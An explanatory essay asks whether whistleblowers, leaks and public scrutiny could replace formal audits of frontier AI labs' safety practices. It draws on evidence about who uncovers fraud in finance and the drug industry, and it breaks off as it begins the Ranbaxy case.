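# Can employee whistleblowing and public scrutiny substitute for formal audits of AI labs?

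## What does an audit do, and what would it take to replace it?

An audit is a planned examination of an organisation by an independent party who has access to non-public information and states a conclusion at the end. Accountants audit companies' financial statements, and certifiers and testing laboratories do comparable work on aircraft, food and electrical goods. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have had much less independent examination. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing in the paper's full sense, with deep access to a lab's private information, did not yet exist.

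*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that most of what outsiders know about practices inside the labs comes from the labs themselves. The rest comes from employees who report something their company would rather keep quiet, and from journalists, researchers and customers who find things out from outside. None of them needs an auditing contract with the lab, and an employee may already know what an auditor would take months to find. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether they could do the auditors' work.

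### What there is to catch

Many labs publish a safety framework, which states which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. Microsoft's, for instance, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyberoperations and advanced autonomy. A lab can fall short of its framework by skipping a test, running it on a different version of the model, or publishing only the favorable results. It can also run the test properly and then ignore a result that should have led to stronger safeguards.

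Other unsafe conduct has little to do with testing. A lab may poorly protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. It may also conceal an incident, or use an unreleased model internally with wider permissions and fewer safeguards than any public product has. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that external evaluators currently leave the risks of such internal use largely unexamined.

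Not all of this is illegal. Bommasani and colleagues, writing for California's governor in June 2025, gave the example of a lab that releases a model without following its own safety protocol, which may clearly pose a risk yet violate no existing law. For example, a lab might promise to test every new model for its ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If the test takes three weeks and the launch is in one, an executive might approve the release without it, and the accompanying safety report might still state that the lab assessed biological risk and found it acceptable. Perhaps a dozen employees would know that nobody ran the test.

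### Who might find out

Whistleblowing is a current or former insider's report of suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. This follows a 1985 definition by the researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, which is perhaps the most frequently used, according to *The Sound of Silence* from the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada. Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing*, a textbook case study, uses a narrower definition that covers only people who go to a party they are not authorised to contact, intending to stop the wrong. That would exclude an engineer who uses the company's own hotline, which is an important channel at AI labs. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees raise concerns about the framework and its implementation, anonymously if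 they wish.

A leak occurs when an insider passes information to the press or the public without authorisation, usually anonymously. Unlike a whistleblower, a leaker need not allege that anything is wrong, and may disclose only a launch date or a salary table. The two overlap when an employee sends proof of the skipped test to a newspaper. Even then, the route matters, because a regulator can ask a witness further questions but can't do so when all it has is an unsigned document.

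Public scrutiny is checking by people with no privileged access: journalists, researchers, campaigners, customers, and third parties harmed by the technology. Bommasani and colleagues say these people are often the first to identify technological harms. They also point to the thousands of outside testers, whose number and variety no lab's own staff can match.

People often confuse a formal audit with an outside evaluation, which is a third party's test of a model or study of an incident. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures something, from verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit, as they describe it, involves both. They warn against what they call an abstraction error, where someone examines one part of a lab correctly but draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. An evaluator whom the lab invites to test the new model's knowledge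 of biology could make this error. The evaluator might run the missing test, find the model harmless, and never learn that the lab had skipped its own.

Internal audit is a checking function inside the company, sometimes staffed by contractors, that reports directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues list release gates, the points at which someone must approve a model before it goes further, among the things it could check. Internal auditors have unrestricted access in principle, but the public learns what they found only if someone passes it on.

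Unlike all of these, government inspection rests on legal power. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, part of the international rules for auditors of financial statements, states that an audit is not an official investigation and that auditors have no power of search. By contrast, the FDA, which regulates food and medicines in the US, has statutory authority to inspect facilities at reasonable times and in a reasonable manner, and interprets this as covering whatever the inspection reasonably requires. For AI, the European Commission's summary of *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act describes powers to evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the models, including their source code.

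| Channel | What people in it can see | What sets it off | Who must act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Whatever their own jobs reveal | One person's decision to speak | The manager, board or regulator who hears the report |
| Leak | The material an insider passes on | One person's decision, and usually an editor's | The lab under public pressure, or officials who read the news |
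| Public scrutiny | Released products, published documents, visible harm | Curiosity, a grievance, an accident | The lab, its customers, lawmakers |
| Outside evaluation | A model or an incident, as far as the agreed access goes | Usually an agreement with the lab | Usually the lab |
| Formal audit | Private records, systems and staff within an agreed scope | A schedule, or an event such as a release | The board, and whoever relies on the conclusion |
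| Internal audit | In principle, anything in the company | A plan the board has approved | The board and management |
| Government inspection | Whatever the law lets officials demand | An official programme or a complaint | The agency, within its powers |

Insiders are in the best position to notice the skipped test, because they were there and need no special access or method. But an insider has to know both that the lab promised the test and that nobody ran it, and in a large company one team can easily assume that another did the work. Someone who knows both then has to decide that speaking up is worth the risk. Legal protection affects that decision, and a law that covers only reports of lawbreaking may not cover a report of a broken promise.

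An outside reader starts with the published documents. If the lab had left biological risk out of its safety report, a reader could have found the omission in an afternoon by comparing the report with the framework. The vague line is much harder to assess, and vague lines are common. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) examined leading labs' disclosures and found the results often too vague to inform policy. It also found that labs rarely evaluate a model both before and after adding safeguards, and that results from only one of those versions can mislead.

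Researchers can test the released model themselves, where the lab's terms of service permit it, but their results would not show whether the lab skipped its own test. If they find that the model does help with weapons, that is an important discovery, perhaps more important than the skipped test, but the lab may have run the test badly, or run it well and ignored the result. If they find the model harmless, the lab may still have skipped the test and released a harmless model by luck.

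Whether a formal auditor would catch the skip depends on how deep the audit goes. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors who spend a few weeks on one system and mostly accept the company's statements without checking them cannot detect a gap between its paperwork and its practice. Auditors who have months to read release checklists and decision records, interview staff and rerun a sample of the lab's own tests could confirm whether the lab had respected its release gate. But they could still miss the skip if this model fell outside their sample or if several people had forged the records, and they might arrive long after the launch. An internal auditor stationed at the gate could stop the release, provided the board backed the auditor against the executive.

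### Four jobs

Detection, which happens when someone outside the group responsible for a problem first learns of it, is only one possible purpose of an audit, and auditors make modest claims about it. Under the international standard, they are expected to look for material misstatements due to fraud as well as error. But the standard also states that collusion can defeat their procedures, and that finding a fraud later does not by itself show that the auditor did poor work. Brundage and colleagues use the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between this mandate and the public belief that a clean audit rules out fraud.

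Deterrence works earlier, by preventing misconduct that people would commit if they did not expect to be caught. If auditors are due in the spring to read the release records, the executive in the example knows in advance who will find out. If only colleagues might talk, discovery depends on the loyalties and fears of a dozen people. Brundage and colleagues expect both audits and whistleblowing to deter misconduct. In their view, labs that anticipate independent review may invest in safeguards sooner, and labs whose staff feel safe going to the government are less likely to mislead anyone. These are predictions, because there have been so few audits of labs to observe.

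The audit function that matters most for replacement is assurance, meaning justified confidence that someone has looked and found things in order. Under the international standard, the purpose of an audit is to raise the confidence of the people who use the financial statements. The standard requires "reasonable" assurance, which it defines as high but not absolute.

The absence of complaints is weaker evidence than a clean audit conclusion, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that labs skip a promised test in 10 of every 100 releases, and that insiders reveal 3 of those 10. Labs still skipped the test in 7 of the 97 releases that drew no complaint, or about 7 percent, which is only slightly better than the original 10 percent. Now suppose that auditors examine all 100 releases and catch 9 of the 10. Of the 91 releases that receive a clean conclusion, 1 skipped the test, or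 about 1 percent.

This arithmetic doesn't favour auditors as such. If insiders revealed 9 in 10 skipped tests, their silence would be as good evidence as a clean audit, and anyone who thinks whistleblowing can give assurance must assume a similar rate. But that rate is hard to know. An auditor's detection rate is uncertain too (the international standard treats risk assessment as a matter of professional judgment, not precise measurement), but auditors record what they examined and how, so another expert can judge whether the work would have exposed a skipped test. Insiders' silence comes with no such record. It may mean that the lab ran the test, or that the dozen employees who know otherwise are afraid of losing their income. Auditors can learn something even from silence because they ask questions, and under the standard, management's refusal to confirm a fact in writing counts as evidence.

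Finally, auditors cannot make corrections alone. In the example, correction means running the test now and restricting or withdrawing the model if the result is bad. Only the lab can do that, or an authority with the power to order it. A financial auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence may decline to give an opinion or resign, which alarms investors but does not force anyone to act. Brundage and colleagues expect labs to fix many faults before the auditors publish, and they leave the enforcement of rules to governments. Whistleblowers and journalists also rely on others to act, so an audit has no great advantage here over a well-documented leak. In either case, correction depends on whether the person who receives the finding has the power and the will to use it.

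### Substitutes and complements

One channel is a substitute for another if it does the other's job, so that we could drop the other and lose nothing. Two channels are complements if each makes the other more useful. The same pair can be substitutes for one job and complements for another. A tip from an employee may spare the auditors a search, in which case it substitutes for some of their detection work. It may also help them choose which of forty releases to examine, which makes both the tip and the audit more useful. Audits can help whistleblowers too. Once a lab has to confirm in writing to an auditor that it ran the biological test, an employee who knows it didn't can report a specific false statement instead of a vague line in a public document. Brundage and colleagues regard whistleblower protection as a complement to auditing, and their most demanding kind of audit would include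 bounties for staff who disclose computing power that the lab has not accounted for.

People who say that insiders and the public can replace auditors may be making a weak claim, that these channels find more problems than audits do, or a strong one, that nothing is lost without audits. The weak claim is only about detection, and it could be true while the strong claim is false. Insiders might expose twenty scandals for every one that auditors expose, yet miss faults that nobody inside has noticed and leave customers unable to tell a careful lab from one whose problems haven't come out. Counting the problems each channel finds also leaves out the misconduct that audits deter.

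The strong claim could also be true because the audits are bad. If auditors depend on the lab for their fees and do only perfunctory checks in return, their clean conclusions carry no information, and dropping the audits would lose nothing even if no employee ever spoke up. Dropping them might even help, since false assurance can be worse than none. The quality of the audits therefore matters as much as employees' willingness to speak up. The weak claim is easier to check, by counting who first exposed past cases of wrongdoing. AI labs have too short a history of audits for such a count, but finance has a long one.

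## Who uncovers fraud in finance?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) is the most careful count of who exposes fraud at large companies. It covers the frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. The three economists wanted to test common assumptions about who catches fraud. Legal scholars tended to expect auditors and the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to catch it, or else private lawyers. Finance scholars expected investors to do so, since their money was at stake.

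The economists began with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders had filed under federal securities law. Law firms file such suits almost automatically when bad news hits a share price, so few important frauds would be missing. The greater danger was that many of the suits were baseless. The economists kept only suits against large domestic companies, which left 501. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million, along with a few special categories, which left 230. Finally, they removed 14 in which the company had made an optimistic forecast and could not have known that it would turn out wrong. The remaining 216 include Enron, WorldCom and HealthSouth. These are alleged frauds, because companies almost always settle such suits without admitting anything.

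For each case the economists read about 800 news articles, looking for whoever set events in motion. This was often not the person newspapers later called the whistleblower. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, the press called an employee, Sherron Watkins, the whistleblower, but the economists credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*. A law student and at least one of the economists classified each case separately, all three economists discussed the doubtful ones, and a year later they classified everything again without looking at their first answers. They also checked their dates against share prices. In the two days around the date they had picked, a company's shares fell by about 20 percent on average, after adjusting for the wider market, so investors probably learned something new then.

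Employees and short sellers were hard to identify as the source of a discovery. An employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist who then got the credit, so the employees' share is, if anything, too low. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also have reasons to stay hidden, so the economists credited them with a case whenever bets against the company had risen far above their usual level in the three months before the news broke. That rule reassigned 17 cases to short sellers, but it may credit them with too many, since traders may have been acting on a rumour that somebody else started.

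In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem. People outside that group revealed the other 152:

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 16% |
| Media | 20 | 13% | 23% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 9% |
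| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 7% |
| SEC | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 5% | 2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 4% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 2% |

Employees found as many frauds as auditors and the SEC combined. But no single group found more than about a sixth of the cases, so anyone relying on employees alone would have missed most of these frauds, or at least learned of them later.

The shares differ a little from those in the 2007 draft, where Dyck and colleagues credited employees with 19 percent, industry regulators with 16, auditors and the media with 14 each, and the SEC with 6. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the draft, reports a sample of 230 cases, the number before the final version's last filter removed 14. Removing those cases must account for some of the change, and the economists may also have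 reclassified others. The auditors' share fell the most between versions, but the order of importance is much the same.

The 64 cases that companies revealed themselves are harder to interpret. They would include any fraud that an internal auditor found and the board then announced, but most followed a change of managers or a financial crisis. Fraud that internal controls stop early may also never reach the newspapers. The economists therefore draw no conclusion about how well internal controls work, and nobody can use their study to rank internal auditors against employees.

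### Access and motive

The economists use two factors to explain why these people found the frauds and those whose job it was did not: how easily someone can get the information, and what they gain by revealing it. An employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, whereas a securities regulator has to search for it among thousands of companies.

To quantify this, the economists used a statistical model in which each fraud had ten possible detectors, one for each row of the table. A detector who stood to gain money directly was 23 percentage points more likely to expose the fraud. Career benefits added 11.5 points, and inside access added 15. But when they gave more weight to the costlier frauds, the effect of inside access was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They take this to mean that outsiders will make the effort to investigate when the fraud is big enough.

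This is good news for public scrutiny of AI labs, which are among the most closely watched companies in the world. In finance, people without an inside job or legal powers did a great deal. Short sellers, analysts, journalists, clients, competitors, shareholders and law firms together revealed 80 of the 152 frauds, or just over half. (Analysts are a borderline case, because until 2000 they could talk privately with the executives of the companies they covered.)

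But analysts and short sellers typically found fraud by comparing a company's financial reports with what they knew of its industry. US law requires listed companies to publish these reports in a standard form and to have auditors check them every year. A short seller who finds a contradiction in audited accounts has found the fraud before the auditor did, but has also relied on a system of disclosure that auditors help to maintain. It is hard to know how many of those 43 cases analysts and short sellers would have found if companies had been free to publish whatever numbers they liked. AI labs have much more freedom over how they report their safety results than listed companies have over their accounts.

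The press did best with famous companies. Its share of detections rises from 13 percent to 23 percent when larger frauds count for more. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* broke 10 of the 11 cases that came from daily newspapers. In the trade press, the *Cancer Letter* broke a story about the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, and *Inside Radio* broke one about the broadcaster Cumulus Media. Still, the economists conclude that the media cannot be expected to watch smaller companies or to catch small, technical violations. Their findings suggest that if a leading AI lab skipped a promised biology test, the press would be more likely to catch it because the lab is famous, but less likely because the violation is technical.

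Journalists, at least, have a career incentive to expose fraud. The economists compared 17 reporters who had exposed a fraud with 154 colleagues in similar jobs at the same publications. Within a year, 18 percent of the reporters who had exposed a fraud had moved to a better job and none to a worse one. Of their colleagues, 10 percent had moved to a better job and 12 percent to a worse one. The sample is small, but the difference persisted after three years.

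Reporters also need an employer that can withstand pressure from the company they are covering. When *Fortune* was preparing a critical article about Enron, the company's chief executive called the reporter unethical, three executives flew to New York to persuade the editors that she was wrong, and the chairman phoned the managing editor to complain. *Fortune* published the article anyway, but a smaller magazine that depended on a few advertisers might not have.

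### The auditor's position

Auditors revealed only 16 of the 152 cases, although they have access that journalists lack and had at least some duty to look for fraud throughout the period. One explanation is that many did not consider looking for fraud their job. The economists quote the head of a large accounting firm, who described an audit as a check on financial statements that relies on information from the company. This is the expectations gap that Brundage and colleagues warn of in AI auditing.

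Another explanation is that exposing a fraud was bad for business. Half of the auditors who did so lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards. By comparison, auditors lost about 15 percent of clients when someone else outside the company exposed the fraud, and about 5 percent of large clients in general. The client nearly always ended the relationship. The economists found no statistically significant sign of a compensating benefit, such as new clients who valued an honest auditor. In one case, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen promoted a partner whom the SEC had suspended for improper conduct in the firm's audit of Waste Management.

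These auditors worked for the managers they were supposed to check, but the rules changed during the study period. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It moved the hiring and firing of auditors from management to a committee of independent directors, banned audit firms from selling consulting work to their audit clients, and required more checks on internal controls. In October 2002, a new professional standard also gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud.

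Auditors revealed 7 of the 114 externally detected frauds that ended before the law (6 percent) and 9 of the 38 that ended after it (24 percent). Before the law, they revealed only frauds that forced the company to restate its accounts, but afterwards they also revealed other kinds. The share of cases revealed by auditors, the SEC and industry regulators together rose from 23 percent to 53 percent.

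Nine cases are few, several reforms happened at once, and people were paying more attention to accounting after Enron. The economists could not tell whether the change would last. But a fourfold rise suggests that the auditors' earlier record was partly a result of how companies had hired them and what the rules had required of them, so it would be a mistake to treat 11 percent, or 6, as the limit of what auditors can find.

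The same law gave new protection to employees who reported fraud, but their share of detections fell from 18 percent to 13 percent. Part of that drop came from auditors finding more fraud, which reduced everyone else's share. If we exclude the auditors' cases from both periods, the employees' share falls only from about 20 percent to 17 percent, and the later figure rests on just five cases. So there is no good evidence that employees became less willing to report fraud, and no evidence that the law made them more willing.

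### What employees risked

One reason may be that the law could help whistleblowers keep their jobs but could do little about colleagues who stopped talking to them or future employers who might not hire them. In 37 percent of the cases that began with employees, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. In 82 percent of those where the name became public, the employee was fired, quit under pressure or lost significant responsibilities.

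George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, appeared on the cover of *Time* and later said he wouldn't blow the whistle again. The lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, predicted that no American corporation would hire Bingham again. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, could not find another job, and someone broke into his home.

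Dyck and colleagues point out that such figures probably understate the danger of speaking up, because the employees who did so presumably expected it to be worth the risk. Nobody knows how many others kept quiet because they had more to lose.

Some employees who spoke up had motives besides conscience. In about a third of the cases, the employee may have wanted to avoid legal liability for taking part. Unionised maintenance workers at America West, an airline, hoped to improve their working conditions. Beatty tried to profit by betting against Dynegy's shares, and stopped when he realised that this would be insider trading. These motives did not make the information less useful, but they do mean that an employee's decision to report may depend on things that have little to do with how serious the problem is.

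Money made a clear difference to whether employees revealed fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can collect between 15 and 30 percent of whatever the government recovers. This matters most in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 7 of the 17 externally detected frauds in healthcare (41 percent), compared with 19 of 135 in all other industries (14 percent).

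The economists considered several other explanations. Rewards might tempt people to invent frauds, but healthcare suits were less often frivolous than other suits. Employees might be more conscientious in heavily regulated industries, or better informed in companies with fewer layers of management. The effect of working in healthcare remained when the economists accounted for either possibility. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 17 cases, but rewards are the most plausible explanation.

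The economists could trace three rewards, two of $35 million and one of $70 million. Jim Alderson, who received the largest after reporting the company Quorum, lost his job and moved through five towns in the next ten years. Suits of this kind took five to ten years to settle, so even the winners had to find some way to support themselves in the meantime.

The economists proposed extending such rewards to corporate fraud in general. NBER's summary raises the concern that employees would find it harder to work together if they might earn a fortune by reporting one another, though the economists knew of no evidence of this in healthcare. Congress has since partly adopted the idea. After Bernie Madoff's $65 billion Ponzi scheme came to light, it authorised the SEC to pay bounties out of the penalties it collects for securities violations. Schneier, in *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program*,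 likens this to tax farming, the old practice of licensing tax collection to private contractors, and expects more abuse once the bounty hunters use AI.

An employee who reports a skipped safety test would not normally qualify for a reward under the False Claims Act unless the lab had also made a false claim for government money. The healthcare figure of 41 percent is therefore a poor guide to how much AI lab employees would reveal today. The 14 percent from other industries is probably closer, although employees may be more willing to report a danger to the public than false accounts.

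### Thefts from employers

A much larger and more recent set of cases comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. ACFE surveyed its certified examiners online between July and September 2025 and asked each to describe the largest fraud they had finished investigating since January 2024. It received 10,276 responses and could use fewer than a quarter of them.

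Tips first revealed the fraud in 43 percent of these cases. Internal audit came next with 15 percent, then management review with 13 percent. External audit found 2 percent, even though 83 percent of the victim organisations had an external audit of their financial statements. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, so they accounted for roughly 24 percent of all detections. Customers and vendors supplied most of the other tips.

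This result is weaker evidence against external auditors than it looks, because the survey covers fraud in which people enrich themselves at the expense of the organisation they work for. Nine in ten cases involved stealing or misusing the organisation's assets, with a median loss of $100,000. Only 6 percent involved false financial statements. A theft of $100,000 can be too small to matter to a large company's accounts, and auditors look for material misstatements, not every theft.

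The frauds that external auditors did find were unusually large. Their median loss was more than $300,000, over twice the median for frauds uncovered by tips. This fits the idea that auditors pass over small thefts and sometimes catch big ones, although the evidence comes from only a few dozen cases.

ACFE's cases came from examiners, most of whom worked in-house for a single organisation. Internal auditors made up 22 percent of the examiners and external auditors only 2 percent. In-house examiners would know most about problems reported to the organisation itself. Organisations told the media about the fraud in only 1 percent of the cases. The survey is therefore good evidence that employees tell their employers about theft, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would tell the public when the employer is at fault.

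At an AI lab, it matters a great deal whether a report helps the company or accuses it. A manager will usually be grateful to learn that an employee is padding expenses. But an employee who reports that an executive released a model without its biology test may be reporting to the people who approved the release. In the ACFE cases, tips made outside a formal hotline most often went to the whistleblower's direct supervisor.

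ACFE also compared organisations with and without various safeguards. Those with externally audited financial statements had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 at those without, and their typical fraud lasted 12 months instead of 15. Whistleblower hotlines were associated with the same difference in losses and a slightly larger difference in duration (12 months instead of 17). Surprise audits were associated with larger differences than either, with losses about half as large and frauds that lasted 8 months instead of 16.

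These comparisons do not prove that the safeguards caused the difference. Larger organisations are far more likely to have hotlines and audits, but they also tend to have many other safeguards. Still, the pattern is consistent with external audits helping in ways that a count of first detections would miss. An auditor's questions may make a thief more cautious, or prompt a manager to check an account and find the problem first, in which case the manager gets the credit.

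Training employees in fraud awareness may encourage tips, but probably by less than ACFE suggests. Of the employees whose tips exposed a fraud, 71 percent had received such training and 29 percent had not, from which ACFE concludes that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit such a tip. But 67 percent of the organisations surveyed trained their employees, so we would expect most of the tips to come from trained employees even if training had no effect. Allowing for this, trained employees were only about 20 percent more likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud.

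### Forty percent of fraud

The ACFE survey is probably also the source of a statistic used in the debate over AI. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative, states that whistleblower protections surface 40 percent of fraud in other industries, while internal audits surface only 16.5 percent. The guide cites a 2018 law review article. Its figures match those in ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), which attributed 39.1 percent of detections to tips and 16.5 percent to internal audit.

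The guide overstates the survey's finding. The 39.1 percent includes tips from everyone, and many come from customers and vendors, who do not need employment protection. The survey also did not test what legal protections achieve. Some employees would have spoken without them, and the one relevant comparison, from before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, found no increase. But the guide's basic point still holds. On the 2026 figures, employees' tips alone account for about 24 percent of detections, compared with 15 percent for internal audit.

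Even so, we can learn little from the comparison about independent audits of AI labs. Internal auditors can look at expense claims and purchasing all year, so they are well suited to finding theft, whereas external auditors usually come to check the accounts. The 2016 survey listed external audit separately, at 3.8 percent of detections, so the guide could have made audits look much worse by quoting that figure.

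The share of frauds that external auditors find depends on which frauds we count and how. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, the figure for 2006 was 12 percent, but respondents could name more than one method of detection for the same case. Among the large corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, auditors found 11 percent overall and 24 percent after 2002. Auditors find more fraud when it is in the documents they have come to examine, and perhaps more still when the people they are examining can't dismiss them.

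An audit of an AI lab's safety claims would look directly for skipped tests, so the auditors of large companies after 2002 are a better comparison than the ones who overlooked a $100,000 theft. Even those post-2002 auditors exposed only about a quarter of the externally detected frauds.

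## Who uncovers wrongdoing in the drug industry?

Unlike most companies in the finance studies, drug companies face a government agency that can keep their products off the market. In the US, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first test it on people in clinical trials and send the results to the FDA. The maker of a generic drug, a copy of an existing medicine, must show that the copy reaches the bloodstream in the same way as the original. FDA inspectors visit factories and some of the hospitals and clinics that run trials.

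The agency still depends on data that the companies produce themselves. Gary Buehler ran the FDA's office of generic drugs for ten years. He is quoted in *Dirty medicine*, a *Fortune* investigation (Eban, 2013), as saying that the approval system needs applicants to behave ethically, or "the whole house of cards will fall down."

The False Claims Act rewards people who expose fraud against the government, which gives people in the drug industry a reason to report applicants who break the rules. It can also apply to illegal marketing if the government pays for the resulting prescriptions. The whistleblower sues the company on the government's behalf and files the complaint under seal, so the court keeps it secret while the Department of Justice investigates. If the department takes over the case, the company nearly always settles or loses, and it can owe three times the government's loss plus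 a fine for each false claim. If the department declines, the whistleblower may continue alone but rarely recovers much.

By 2010, whistleblowers were starting about 90 percent of US healthcare fraud cases, according to *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010). Almashat and colleagues at the campaign group Public Citizen found that cases started by whistleblowers made up 9 percent of drug companies' payouts to the government in the 1990s and 67 percent in the decade after. These figures count lawsuits and money, so they overrepresent wrongdoing that costs the government money.

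### Twenty-six whistleblowers

Kesselheim and colleagues studied what whistleblowers experience when they bring a case against a drug company. They interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers involved in 17 such cases that settled between January 2001 and March 2009. Twenty-two of the 26 had worked for the company they sued.

Sixteen of these 22 insiders noticed the wrongdoing after joining a new company or being promoted. Longer-serving colleagues had presumably seen the same practices and got used to them, or decided that objecting was too risky. The number of employees who know about a problem is therefore a poor predictor of whether one of them will report it.

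Eighteen of the 22 insiders first tried to fix the problem internally. One started with the head of the department and worked up to the chief executive. Managers told four insiders that the conduct was legal. They dismissed the complaints of twelve others and told them to follow orders. Complaining internally could also expose a whistleblower later. The court might keep the whistleblower's name secret, but if only one person had objected, the company could easily guess who had sued it.

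Eighteen of the 22 insiders said that their companies had pressured them. At least eight described ruinous financial losses, including one who lost two houses and all their retirement savings. Half of the 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems. The cases took almost five years on average, and by the end only 2 of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry.

The 26 whistleblowers had all won their cases. They received a median of $3 million after taxes and lawyers' fees, with amounts ranging from $100,000 to $42 million. Most felt that the money was not worth what they had gone through, although 22 still thought they had done something important. People whose cases failed may have gone through as much and received nothing, so the typical whistleblower's experience is probably worse.

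All 26 whistleblowers in the study by Kesselheim and colleagues said that the reward had not motivated them to sue. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011) doubted this and pointed to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that earned $155.6 million from settlements in a single month. Kesselheim and colleagues also acknowledge that people may give the answer that makes them look good. But only 6 of the 26 had set out to use the False Claims Act. Others had gone to a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, and ended up suing for fraud. Rewards may work partly by giving lawyers a reason to take on long cases that could end in a large recovery.

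### Conversations in doctors' offices

Doctors in the US may prescribe a drug "off label", for a purpose or a group of patients that the FDA has not approved, but companies may not promote such uses. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* (Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert, 2011) analysed 41 complaints from 55 whistleblowers about illegal off-label promotion. Thirty-nine of the whistleblowers were sales representatives, eleven were managers, and five were doctors from outside the companies.

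Most complaints alleged that the company had paid or rewarded doctors (35 of 41) or misrepresented the evidence to them (31 of 41). Twenty-five described efforts to hide the off-label marketing. In some companies, lawyers warned staff against it while managers told them to carry on. One whistleblower said his company put labels on its off-label material forbidding staff to show it to doctors, but designed the labels to be easy for sales representatives to remove.

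An auditor who read that company's files would have found a sensible policy, with legal warnings and labels to match, but the violation took place in private conversations. Kesselheim and colleagues could not see how anyone except an insider or a doctor could have exposed many of these practices.

That conclusion may be too strong, since it rests only on complaints by whistleblowers. In the UK, the drug industry polices its own marketing through a body that hears complaints. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* examined 74 off-label cases there between 2003 and 2012. Rival companies brought 42 of them, health professionals brought 16, and the body's own monitoring led to one. Employees, who could not receive a share of a fraud recovery, brought at most a handful. Competitors exposed little of the corporate fraud uncovered in the US, but drug companies' sales representatives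 visit the same doctors, so they have a good chance of learning what their rivals are doing. AI labs also compete for the same customers, and can test one another's products once they are on sale.

### What inspectors knew and doctors didn't

FDA inspectors who visit a clinical trial site spend several days checking its records. They may compare a doctor's notes on a patient with the data the site reported to the drug company. In fiscal year 2013, about 2 percent of 644 such inspections received the worst of three ratings, which calls for official action. The FDA normally disregards data from sites with that rating when it judges a drug.

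In *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2015), Seife, who teaches journalism at New York University, investigated whether doctors ever hear about the misconduct that FDA inspectors find. He used freedom of information requests and searches of the FDA's website to gather documents on 421 inspections with the worst rating. The documents mentioned about 600 trials, but the agency had blacked out so much that he could identify only 101. For 57 of these, he could link specific violations to a trial with published results. In 22 of the 57, the FDA had cited researchers for false information.

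The 57 trials led to 78 journal articles, 3 of which mentioned the problems. For 59 of the 78, the inspection had ended at least six months before publication, so there was usually time to mention them. Seife found no later corrections or retractions that dealt with the violations.

Some of the omissions were serious. In a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban, 8 of the 16 sites the FDA inspected got the worst rating, and the agency judged the whole study unreliable. The article on the trial's results doesn't mention this. In a chemotherapy trial, a researcher falsified laboratory results to hide a patient's poor kidney and liver function. The first dose killed the patient, and the researcher went to prison. None of the articles about the trial mention the fraud or the death.

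Seife's sample is the worst inspections he could identify despite the redactions, so it cannot show how often published trials are unsound. It does show that inspectors can detect a problem, and their agency can act on it, without the people who rely on the research finding out. A journalist had to connect the two sets of documents, and he could do so only because inspectors had already carried out the inspections.

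The FDA was similarly discreet about Cetero Research, a company that tested drugs for manufacturers. According to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, an FDA agent had made many routine visits to Cetero's Houston laboratory over a decade. In May 2010 he returned with two colleagues because a former employee had alleged that the company manipulated its test data. The next year the FDA announced that years of Cetero's studies were potentially worthless, but it did not name the drugs involved.

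### Ranbaxy

The Indian company Ranbaxy was the first foreign maker of generic drugs to sell in the US. Eban reconstructed its fraud from interviews, FDA and court records, and more than 1,000 confidential company documents.

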